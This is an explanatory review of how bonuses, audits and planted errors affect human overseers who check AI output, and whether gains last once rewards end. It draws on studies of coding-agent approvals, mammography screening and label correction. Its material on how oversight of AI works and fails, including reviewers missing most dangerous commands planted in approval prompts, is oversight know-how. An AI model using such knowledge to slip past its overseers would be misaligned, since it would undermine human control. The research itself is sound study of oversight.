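# Incentives for people who oversee AI: do improvements last after rewards and evaluation end?

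## What human overseers of AI do, and how lasting improvement is measured

Human overseers check what an AI system produces while it is in use. They may approve the output, or correct or override it when it is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses, and hospitals, software firms and data-labelling companies already employ overseers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) calls oversight effective when the overseer can detect faulty output and intervene to prevent harm. It uses four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to do the job (not drunk or exhausted, for example), and be motivated to do it properly.

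Money, audits and tests act mainly on motivation. Overseers may well become more attentive if their employer pays them for the errors they catch, watches them work, or tests them once a year. Whether they keep checking as carefully after the bonuses and audits end is a separate question. Researchers have seldom studied this directly in AI overseers, and most of the evidence comes from patients, clinicians and other workers under similar schemes.

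### Three overseers at work

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on the developer's machine. It may stop midway through a task to ask permission to read a file or run a command, and the developer approves or rejects the action. Later, the developer reviews the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that care in reviewing code did not carry over to approving actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference well within chance. Careful code review cannot make up for careless approval, because a command can delete data and leave no trace in the finished code. These figures are self-reported, and developers are probably more likely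 to understate their carelessness than to overstate it.

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer oversee AI differently. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 screening sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI system. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. When a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. Among some 261,000 women screened with AI support, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, of which 204 led to a cancer diagnosis. They rejected just over half of the alerts and could not know at the time whether a rejection was a mistake.

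The third job is correcting labels. AI developers need large amounts of labelled data, and increasingly a model proposes the label and a person corrects it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They measured undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that a worker accepts, and overcorrection, the share of right suggestions that a worker marks as wrong. Both are needed because a worker who rejects every suggestion would get a perfect score on undercorrection alone.

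Undercorrection is often a symptom of over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when one's own judgement, or a check, would have given a better result. Over-reliance can be severe even among professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not carry over to clinical practice. Still, it is hard to attribute such a steep fall among radiologists to a lack of knowledge.

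### Why effort is hard to see

An overseer who studies a correct output and approves it leaves the same record as one who approves it without looking. Suppose an AI system is right 95 times in 100. An overseer who approves everything will judge 95 outputs correctly, while one who checks each output, catches four of the five errors and raises no false alarms will judge 99 correctly. The employer sees 100 approvals from the first and 96 from the second, but can't tell from the log alone whether the four rejections were correct.

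Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that users click reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, and does not necessarily mean that trust is growing.

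To test how well people review approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure, because it published the result while announcing an automatic replacement for the prompts. The testers were also not protecting their own projects. But the experiment had a known right answer, which an approval log lacks.

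Time on task is a poor measure of how well people oversee AI. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds both on items they got right and on items they got wrong. Workers who took longer overall were somewhat more accurate in the regressions, but the raw correlation was close to zero. In the German screening programme, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal and 30 seconds for scans the software left unclassified. Readers may have been dividing their attention sensibly or deferring to the tag, and reading times alone can't show which.

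Results are also slow to show whether an overseer is careful. Screening in Eisemann and colleagues' study found about six cancers per thousand women, so a careless reader can go a long time without an obvious miss. A miss doesn't necessarily mean that someone made too little effort. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required a grasp of the reporting rules. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but workers may not have read them or may not have understood them. A bonus might get people to read the rules but would do little for their understanding.

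### Bonuses, monitoring and tests

When employers cannot observe effort, they reward or inspect something close to it. An incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on what the overseer does or achieves. Monitoring means recording or observing the overseer's behaviour, with or without a reward attached. Periodic evaluation is assessment at intervals, such as an audit week or an annual test.

Actual schemes tend to combine payment with monitoring. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a video-captioning operation where annotators receive base pay for submitting work and a bonus if it is correct, which they lose if a reviewer has to fix their errors. Reviewers earn a bonus for fixing mistakes and pay a penalty when they are wrong. Someone above the reviewers audits their work at random. An annotator who does well on three batches, roughly a hundred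 videos, becomes a reviewer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a paper on paying people in AI-assisted labelling, also combines the two.

Such mixtures make persistence harder to judge. If the company above stopped the bonuses but kept the audits, and accuracy held up, the audits might be the reason. A description of withdrawal, the point at which an incentive, monitoring or evaluation stops, therefore has to specify which of these stopped.

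### The four phases of a persistence study

Persistence is the part of an improvement that remains after withdrawal, measured against a control group of similar people who never had the scheme. A study that can detect it has four phases:

1. **Baseline.** Researchers measure both groups before anything changes, ideally after assigning people to them at random.
2. **Scheme in force.** One group gets the bonus, monitoring or test, and researchers measure both again.
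3. **Withdrawal.** The scheme stops on a known date, and the overseers know that it has stopped.
4. **Follow-up.** Researchers go on measuring both groups for weeks or months.

Many studies of incentives end at the second phase, so they can establish only that a bonus works while someone is paying it.

The result of a full study fits into one number, the retained share:

retained share = (treated − control, after withdrawal) / (treated − control, while the scheme was in force)

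A team of overseers might catch 60% of the AI's errors before a bonus scheme, 80% during it and 65% some months after it ends. How much of the gain they kept depends on how the control group's catch rate changed over the same period.

| | Before | During | After | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers with the bonus | 60% | 80% | 65% | |
| Control group, if flat | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5/20 = 25% |
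| Control group, if drifting up | 60% | 62% | 63% | 2/18 = 11% |

If the control group stayed flat, a quarter of the improvement lasted. If the control group instead rose to 62% and then 63%, perhaps through practice, most of what seemed to last would have happened anyway, and the retained share drops to 11%. Performance can change like this without any incentive. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review an earlier reader's marks in a simulated workflow. The radiologists corrected errors at a rate of 19.1% when they knew whether the earlier reader was a person or an AI, and 13.6% when they did not. A software update that changed one line on the screen during a bonus trial could shift detection by several points, and researchers without a control group would attribute the change to the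 bonus.

The retained share is unstable because it divides one difference by another. Suppose the two-point gap at follow-up has a margin of error of three points either way. The true share could then be anywhere from about −6% to 28%, even if the researchers knew the effect during the scheme exactly. The share also doesn't show how large the effect was. A scheme that raised detection by two points and kept one retains 50%, but few employers would care about so small a gain. Detection should never be the only measure, because overseers who learned to flag everything would score very well on it while their overcorrection rose sharply.

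A single follow-up also gives little information about how quickly an effect fades. The half-life of an effect is the time from withdrawal until the gap between the groups has shrunk to half of what it was during the scheme. In the example with the drifting control group, it is the time the 18-point gap takes to shrink to nine points. If effects fade at a constant proportional rate, a retained share of 11% at twelve weeks implies a half-life of a little under four weeks, and a share of 25% implies six weeks. But the rate may not be constant. An effect may drop sharply in the first week and then level off for a year, and only repeated follow-ups can distinguish that from a slow decline.

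Performance sometimes falls below its original level after a scheme ends, which is called a rebound. If the bonus group dropped to 55% while a flat control group stayed at 60%, the retained share would be −5/20, or −25%. One possible cause of a rebound is crowding-out, in which a person loses their own motivation because of an external reward or surveillance.

### Three declines that look alike

Checking can deteriorate on three different timescales, and only one of them is about persistence.

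People who watch for rare events start to miss more of them within a single work session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, trace the finding to Norman Mackworth's wartime research for the British air force, in which detection fell steeply during the first half hour of a two-hour watch. Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A night's sleep or a change of task may undo this kind of decline, which can occur even while a bonus is on offer.

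A scheme can weaken over months while it is still running, because overseers get used to the bonus or learn which errors the auditors look for. To detect this, researchers compare the treated group's lead over the control group in the first month with its lead in the sixth. The retained share measures a different decline, the one after the scheme is withdrawn.

Comparing measurements taken at different times can make an improvement seem to last less or more than it did. If researchers tested overseers at nine in the morning during an incentive scheme and at the end of a shift after it, they would record a loss caused by fatigue. The choice of comparison point within the scheme also matters. If a bonus raised detection by 20 points in its first month but only 8 in its last, and detection was still 6 points higher at follow-up, then 30% of the early effect survived, or 75% of the final effect.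 A study therefore has to state which point in the scheme it uses for comparison.

### Measuring people who do not know it

Follow-up is difficult because measuring performance is a form of monitoring. If overseers know that someone is scoring their work, the scheme has not fully ended.

Hospitals have seen the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour that comes from knowing one is under observation, in hand washing. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports on an intensive care unit in São Paulo where an electronic system counted how often staff cleaned their hands when they should. The system recorded 70.6% compliance with a human observer in the room and 40.3% with no observer present. The second figure covers the whole day and night, so the time of day may explain some of the gap, but a difference of 30 points is large enough to hide most incentive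 effects. Because of the Hawthorne effect, the American hospital guidance by Glowicz, Landon and colleagues (2023), in *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, advises against using open observation to determine how often staff clean their hands in routine care. To reduce the effect, it suggests unannounced audits, observation periods of 1 to 15 minutes, and observers whom the ward does not know, though staff sometimes still spot the observer.

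An announced follow-up can mislead even when a study has a control group, because people may work differently when they know they are being evaluated. Suppose both groups catch 78% of errors in such a follow-up. The bonus group would seem to have kept nearly all its improvement when compared with its own earlier results, but none when compared with the control group. Neither comparison measures how well these people work when they don't expect to be evaluated.

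The practical way to measure AI overseers' performance is to hide the measurement in their work, for instance by planting known errors that look like any other output. Anthropic partly hid its measurement by telling testers that they were under evaluation but not which behaviour counted. A general notice that checks may come at any time is fairer to staff, but it means some monitoring continues after it has supposedly been withdrawn. Researchers can avoid this problem by using outcomes that emerge without planned checks, such as cancers that appear between screening rounds or faults that users find in released software. These outcomes are rare and slow to appear, so a study that relies on them needs many overseers or a long time.

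## What payment does to the checking of AI output while it lasts

An overseer who approves AI output without checking it may be acting sensibly. Checking takes effort, and an employer who pays the same for every right answer, however the overseer reached it, may pay too little to make that effort worthwhile. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) express this reasoning as a formula in *When Thinking Pays Off*. The formula also predicts what should happen when a reward stops.

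### When accepting the AI's answer pays better than thinking

In their model, a person sees a task together with the AI's answer and either accepts that answer or works the task out alone. The choice depends on five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right. The person sees it as a confidence score, and the model assumes the score is accurate, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.
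- P_H is the probability that the person would be right working alone.
- γ (gamma) is the reward for a correct final answer.
- β (beta) is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is the cost of the effort of working the task out, expressed in the same units as the reward.

Accepting is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β on average. Working alone is worth P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ, because the person spends the effort whether or not the answer turns out right. Comparing the two and rearranging gives the rule for when a person who wants to maximise their earnings should accept the AI's answer:

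P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If checking took no effort, the person would accept the AI's output whenever the AI was at least as likely to be right as they were. The last term lowers that threshold, and lowers it further the more burdensome checking is relative to what is at stake.

Suppose a labelling job pays six pence for a correct answer and there is no fine for a wrong one, so γ + β = £0.06. A worker would be right 80% of the time alone, and avoiding the effort is worth a penny to them. The last term is then 0.01 / 0.06, or about 0.17, and the threshold drops from 0.80 to about 0.63. If the AI is 65% likely to be right, accepting its answer earns 3.9 pence on average, while working alone earns 4.8 pence, or 3.8 pence after subtracting the penny for effort. The worker gains a tenth of a penny by accepting the AI's answer, even though it is wrong 35% of the time, compared with 20% for their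 own. This is over-reliance, but the worker has not misjudged anything, and better information about the AI's accuracy would not change the decision.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ (theta), for people who choose to work alone and get the answer right. The rule becomes:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The distortion disappears when θ = λ / P_H, which in the example is 0.01 / 0.8, or 1.25 pence. The worker would collect this bonus eight times in ten, so it is worth a penny on average, the same as the cost of the effort. The threshold goes back up to 0.80, and the worker accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as likely as the worker to be right.

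If the employer stops the bonus, the threshold returns to 0.63 on the next item. The formula includes only current rewards, costs and probabilities, not habit or past pay, so it predicts a retained share of zero and no rebound below the old threshold. For any improvement to last, another quantity in the formula would have to change while the bonus was running. For example, practice might make checking quicker, which would lower λ.

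An employer could also raise the ordinary reward. Paying 60 pence per correct answer would bring the threshold to 0.78, but at ten times the cost. The bonus is much cheaper, but it's easy to set at the wrong level because effort and ability differ between people and tasks, and the employer can observe neither directly. With a bonus of three pence, the threshold in the example would exceed 1, so the worker would do better to work alone even if the AI were never wrong.

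### Three ways of paying the same people

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each participant had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed the AI's label and one of four confidence levels. Participants could accept the label or classify the photograph themselves on a grid of all 16 categories, where the AI's label no longer appeared. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI did better on ten, people did better on another ten, and the two did about equally well on the rest.

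They assigned 60 participants at random to each of three pay schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80. The baseline group earned six pence for every correct answer. The static group earned three pence for a correct answer and another three if they had solved the item themselves. The dynamic group also earned three pence for a correct answer, plus a six-pence bonus for solving an item themselves if the AI's confidence was below 50%, as it was for half of the photographs.

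| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Final answer correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's label, but accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report the dynamic group's one-point accuracy lead over the baseline as highly significant, but it may well be due to chance. The lead is 0.09 of a standard deviation, which with 60 people in each group would ordinarily give a t statistic of about 0.5. Significance requires about 2. They report 5.0, which an ordinary test would produce only with more than 6,000 people per group. Their analysis gives more weight to participants whose scores are more precise, and the test probably treated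 those weights as if they were extra participants. The fall in acceptance is more than a full standard deviation and would be significant on any reasonable test.

The dynamic group gained most on the photographs where people had the advantage over the AI, getting 57.3% right, compared with 49.9% in the baseline group and 48.2% in the static group. A well-targeted bonus ought to help there, and a gain of seven points would matter in practice. But by the same calculation, even this difference is not statistically significant with groups of 60.

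Part of the drop in acceptance was only apparent, because some participants chose to solve an item and then entered the label they had just seen from the AI. Several said they did this for the bonus. Measuring independence by which button people pressed would therefore greatly overstate it. Not all of the matches in the table are copying, since two honest judgements will often agree, and people who solve more items have more chances to match. Still, copying would help explain an odd result on the photographs where the AI was stronger. The dynamic group accepted the AI's label on 52% of these, compared with 73% in the baseline group, yet their accuracy was higher, at 87% compared with 81%.

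Participants on the dynamic bonus also reported a higher mental workload, averaging about 4.6 on a standard NASA questionnaire, compared with 4.2 in the baseline group. They completed fewer photographs as well, although only the gap between the static and dynamic groups is clearly larger than chance. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of photographs completed gives roughly 16 correct answers per person in the baseline group, 17 under the static bonus and 15 under the dynamic one. An employer who cared about output per hour would have little reason to choose the dynamic bonus, even though it produced the highest accuracy.

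### Does checking stop when the bonus is missing?

One comparison in this experiment resembles withdrawing the reward. Participants in the dynamic group could earn a bonus on some photographs but not others. They accepted the AI's label on 10% of the photographs with a bonus and 45% of those without. These averages are also weighted, so the group's overall figure of 19.9% is not midway between them. People seem to have carried little of their independence over from the photographs with a bonus to those without. This is what the static model predicts, and it would be a bad sign for persistence.

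However, the AI also had low confidence on the photographs with a bonus, and participants could see that confidence on the screen, so they had good reason to reject those labels even without a bonus. The baseline group, who never had a bonus, accepted 73% of the AI's labels where the AI was stronger and 22% where people were stronger. Those two sets don't exactly match the no-bonus and bonus sets, but the 51-point gap shows that acceptance can vary by more than the 35 points in question when no bonus is at stake. Holstein and colleagues don't give the baseline group's acceptance rates for the photographs with and without a bonus, which would be needed to separate the effect of the bonus from that of the AI's low confidence.

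Even without this problem, a photograph that carries no bonus differs from the end of a bonus scheme. Time was limited, so workers had reason to hurry through the lower-paying items and save time for the higher-paying ones. A worker whose bonus has ended for good has no such reason to hurry. The ordinary reward was also lower in the dynamic group, at three pence instead of six. In the worked example, this alone would lower the threshold from 0.63 to 0.47, so the model predicts more over-reliance on these items than in a job that never had a bonus.

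Holstein and colleagues use the accuracy results to argue that the bonus directed effort to the photographs that carried it rather than raising motivation in general. The dynamic group was significantly more accurate than the baseline group on photographs with a bonus (53.7% compared with 52.4%), but not on the others (79.6% compared with 78.6%). These gains of 1.3 and 1.0 points are too similar to show that only one is real. To find out whether checking stops when the reward ends, researchers would have to assign the bonus at random among photographs with the same AI confidence, and then end it for everyone.

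### Bonuses that bought little or no accuracy

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind offered a larger reward for a harder job and gained almost nothing. They asked Prolific workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already rated the sentences, and the comparison covers the 280 on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right about only 60.5% of these, so people had room to improve on it. Some workers had no help, others saw web search results and quotations that the AI had selected, and a further group also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

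The bonus equaled a worker's hourly rate and went to anyone who rated at least six sentences with at least 80% accuracy. Workers without AI help got 68.9% right with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Those who saw only search results and quotations got 72.4% right with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Workers who saw the AI's verdicts also scored slightly lower with the bonus than without. None of these differences was significant. The bonus also did not eliminate over-reliance. When both groups could earn it, workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided workers on sentences the AI had rated wrongly. Jain and colleagues had reason to expect the bonus to reduce over-reliance, because an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that higher rewards do so.

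The one exception was that unaided workers with a bonus correctly judged 67.1% of the sentences that the AI had misjudged, compared with 61.4% for unaided workers without one. The difference is only just statistically significant, and it is one of many comparisons. It also can't reflect reduced over-reliance, because these workers never saw the AI's rating. Jain and colleagues suggest that money may have helped with the harder sentences.

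This null result has some weaknesses. In the two groups with AI help, the workers offered a bonus did their ratings a week after those who weren't. Workers averaged about 70% on the difficult sentences, which suggests that many could not have reached the 80% bar. The instructions also urged everyone to put quality before quantity and explained why fact-checking matters, so the workers without a bonus may already have been trying hard.

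Beck and colleagues also found no benefit from a bonus in their experiment on checking emissions figures. They offered half of the workers an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were in the most accurate tenth. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy, undercorrection or overcorrection. The researchers suggest that the task was too hard for extra effort to help, or that the bonus was too small or seemed unattainable. A worker of average ability could expect to gain about 7.5 pence from it, less than 4% of the basic pay, and nobody could know during the task whether they were in the top tenth.

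Although the distant prize for good work did not change workers' behaviour in the same experiment, a small amount of extra effort for each rejection did. Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half did. This fits Holstein and colleagues' model, in which a higher λ makes people accept more. Overall accuracy did not fall, because these workers also rejected fewer correct figures.

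Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than money. Those who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably. In the model's terms, people who like AI may overestimate P_AI. A bonus can compensate them for the effort of checking, but someone who is sure that the AI is right sees no reason to check.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) compared extra pay with better instructions in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. Their 307 participants labelled images themselves rather than reviewing an AI's labels, so the evidence on oversight is indirect. Some participants were given clear rules (like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour), some incomplete rules, and some vague standards (like a ban on "excessive speed"). Within each group, some earned a flat £4.50, and others could earn £3 more for accuracy.

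Clear rules raised accuracy by 14% compared with vague standards. The financial incentive, worth two thirds of the basic pay, raised it by only 3%. Participants given both were the most accurate, at about 87%, and the slowest. They took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the fastest group, which had neither. Laux and colleagues conclude that rules were the cheaper way to improve accuracy. Rules can also stay on the screen after the money for bonuses runs out, which is an advantage for anyone who wants the improvement to last.

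### Tasks where trying harder helps

Experiments on paid online work produced a similar disagreement more than a decade ago. Some found that bonuses improved quality and others found that they did not. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, explained much of the difference with the idea of an effort-responsive task, one where a person can produce better work by putting in more effort.

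Ho and colleagues inserted 20 spelling mistakes into short articles and asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to find them. The job paid $0.50, and some workers could earn another $1 if they found 75% of the mistakes that others found. Workers offered this bonus caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers without one. Extra effort helps in proofreading because a second reading is likely to reveal something missed in the first. In later tests, the exact threshold mattered little, but the bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice it.

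Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks, using time spent as a stand-in for effort. Workers who took longer did better only in the tasks where bonuses improved quality. Employers can therefore cheaply predict whether a bonus will help by running the task without one and checking whether slower workers are more accurate.

In Beck and colleagues' task, the raw correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, which suggests that extra effort did little to improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment offers more direct evidence. Workers slowed down when offered a bonus, so the money seems to have increased their effort, but they did not become more accurate.

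Practice did help these workers. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, average accuracy on the difficult sentences among those without AI help had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, about four times the difference the bonus had made. Performance can thus depend heavily on skill and very little on how hard someone tries at the time. In a study of persistence without a control group, researchers could mistake a gain like this for a lasting effect of the bonus.

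This would also explain the large effect on acceptance that Holstein and colleagues found. Anyone can press "solve" instead of "accept", so good enough pay changes this behaviour immediately. Whether people's answers are then any better depends on the photograph and their eyesight.

Saying that a task was not effort-responsive explains nothing if the only evidence is that a bonus failed. Ho and colleagues' test avoids this problem only if researchers apply it beforehand, and even then it can mislead, because people may take longer over a task when they are struggling with it. The bonuses in these studies also differed in ways that could explain the results on their own. Holstein and colleagues displayed the bonus next to each photograph, whereas Jain and colleagues set a threshold for the whole job and Beck and colleagues held a contest. No experiment has offered people the same bonus for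 several kinds of AI checking, which would directly test how much the task matters.

For now, the distinction between tasks where more effort improves checking and tasks where it doesn't is most useful for deciding where a bonus is worth trying. A developer who approves commands without reading them could probably catch more of the dangerous ones by reading them, but a radiologist who has studied a scan carefully and seen nothing may gain little from looking again. Even where effort helps, paying for accuracy works poorly when the AI is rarely wrong, because an overseer who checks nothing earns almost as much as one who checks everything.

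### After the bonus ends

A brief search found no study that withdrew an incentive from people who check AI output and then measured how well they checked without it. In the experiments described here, the researchers report no measurements from after the reward ended. Holstein and colleagues' participants typically finished in 12 minutes, and the researchers say future work should examine whether the effects persist or fade.

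Ho and colleagues came closest to showing what happens when an incentive disappears, though their workers were proofreading human text. Online workers usually know that a client can refuse to pay for poor work. The researchers guaranteed some workers payment if they found at least one mistake. Among workers who were not offered a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. The two groups were different people, so the study did not strictly test withdrawing an incentive. But the fear of losing ordinary pay had about as much effect as the $1 bonus. An employer who ends a bonus normally leaves that fear in place, along with the hope of promotion or further work. If overseers keep checking carefully afterwards, the reason may be these remaining incentives rather than a lasting effect of the bonus.

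Jain and colleagues may already have the data for a first test of persistence. They invited the whole pool of workers back for the later round of fact-checking, and some of those who returned had probably worked for the bonus before. Comparing them with returning workers who had never worked for it would show whether any difference remained, though only among those who chose to come back. Time per sentence would be a better measure than accuracy, because the bonus slowed the workers down but barely changed their accuracy. Nobody has reported whether they kept to the slower pace without it.

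## Why reliable AI weakens accuracy pay, and how planted errors restore it

Paying overseers for accuracy gives them less reason to check as AI improves, because a check can change the result only if the AI has made a mistake. If the AI makes a mistake in one of every ten outputs, a check has at most a one-in-ten chance of earning the overseer anything extra. An employer therefore has to pay more to keep people checking as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this the human–AI contracting paradox in 2025.

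A partly AI-written article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes how managers might respond. They may put off adopting the AI, or use it unsupervised and accept occasional failures. They may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

### What accuracy pay costs as errors get rarer

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, by Qichuan Yin, Ziwei Su and Shuangning Li, generalises the argument. In their model, the AI's output is wrong with probability p. The overseer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e). If the output is wrong, the overseer catches and corrects the error with probability q(e), and otherwise submits the output unchanged. The final output is therefore right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

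The simplest version sets q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and assumes that overseers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average pay. If the employer pays R for each correct output, the overseer gains on average:

R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises pay at the rate pR and the cost of effort at the rate e, so the overseer does best at e = pR. To get an effort of 0.5, enough to catch half of the AI's errors, an employer has to pay R = 5 when p = 0.1 and R = 50 when p = 0.01.

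When p = 0.01, an effort of 0.5 prevents one error in every 200 outputs. The effort costs the overseer 0.125 per output, or 25 per error prevented, so checking is worthwhile if an error would do more than 25 units of damage. But the employer pays nearly 50 per output, or almost 10,000 per error prevented. If an error would do 1,000 units of damage, checking is well worth the effort, but an employer who can pay only for accuracy is better off without it.

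Yin and colleagues prove two results about such schemes. The first applies when overseers are risk-neutral and their pay is linear in the number of correct outputs. To sustain a given level of effort, average pay must be at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on the effort required. Each tenfold fall in the error rate thus raises the minimum tenfold. Random spot checks don't lower this minimum, because an inspected output is as likely as any other to have been correct from the start. An employer who inspects one output in ten has to pay ten times as much for each inspected output that is correct.

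The second result covers any rule that bases pay on accuracy and never pays less for a better record, including thresholds, prizes and pay for agreeing with other overseers. It also allows for risk-averse overseers. If the AI's error rate is p, average pay must be at least μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)), where μ is the value an overseer places on a sum of money and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. For a risk-neutral overseer, the minimum is C log(1/p), which grows far more slowly than 1/p. If the error rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, 1/p grows a hundredfold while log(1/p) triples. The required pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

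The proof of the second result assumes that one payment rule has to work at every error rate, so an employer who rewrites the contract as the AI improves has more options. Suppose p = 0.01 and the overseer receives 82 units if all 100 outputs in a batch are right, and nothing otherwise. The overseer in the example would again choose an effort of 0.5 and would be paid about 61% of the time. This costs the employer about 0.5 per output instead of 50, and longer batches would keep the cost at that level as errors became rarer. However, the employer has to find out whether every output in the batch was right, and an overseer who suspects that an error has already slipped through has no reason to keep checking.

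Both results also assume that pay is never negative. A fine of 50 for each missed error would motivate the same effort as a reward of 50 for each correct output, and would cost the overseer only 0.25 per output on average. But few people would accept the job, because a single fine could cancel the pay for more than a hundred outputs.

Accuracy pay works better if overseers can tell where the AI is likely to fail. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative therefore recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time and all its errors are in a recognisable tenth of its outputs. The error rate there is 10%, so paying 5 per correct output on that tenth is enough. The bonus that Holstein and colleagues tied to low AI confidence follows the same logic, but it gives overseers no reason to look for errors the AI makes with high confidence.

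### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that employers create errors of their own. Each task has a probability ρ (rho) of containing a planted error, to which the employer knows the right answer, and the overseer earns a bonus b for correcting it. The overseer then chooses the effort at which:

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is how much a little more effort adds to the expected bonus, and the right side is how much that extra effort burdens the overseer. In the simple version, this reduces to e = ρb, so effort doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. With ρ = 0.05 and b = 10, effort is 0.5, so the overseer corrects half of the planted errors and earns an average bonus of 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task.

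| AI error rate | Pay per correct output needed for an effort of 0.5 | Average accuracy pay per task | Average planted-error bonus per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.25 |

The employer must also cover fixed pay and the cost of making the planted errors, and one task in twenty yields no new output. Even so, at an error rate of 1%, the bonus is about 53 units per real error caught, compared with almost 10,000 under accuracy pay.

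In simulations with survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues matched the precision of other methods while spending roughly 70% to 80% less. The simulated workers followed the formula, so these savings depend on real overseers doing the same.

The model also leaves out a way to cheat. In the model, an overseer who finds no error always accepts the AI's output, and the bonus depends only on planted errors. But if the task is a yes-or-no label, an overseer could reverse every label without looking and collect every bonus. In the worked example, this would earn 0.5 per task with no effort, compared with 0.125 for honest checking after subtracting the cost of effort, and it would make nearly all of the labels wrong. An employer therefore needs to penalise overcorrection too, for instance by including outputs known to be right and reducing the bonus of anyone who changes them.

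If the employer stops planting errors, ρ and ρb are both zero, and the overseer stops checking. If some ordinary accuracy pay remains, effort falls to the level that pay supports, which is 0.01 at 1 unit per correct output and an error rate of 1%. Like Holstein and colleagues' formula, the model predicts a retained share of zero.

An employer who stopped planting errors without telling anyone might get careful checking for a little longer, because effort depends on what overseers believe about ρ. This would not last long if overseers normally hear about each planted error. At ρ = 0.05, someone who checks 100 outputs a day would see no planted errors on fewer than 1% of days, so after a few such days they would realize the planting had stopped.

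### Whether overseers can spot what the employer planted

For planted errors to work, overseers have to know roughly how often the employer plants them, and the employer can announce that rate. Accuracy pay requires overseers to know the AI's own error rate, which is harder to learn. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because of how they choose what to verify.

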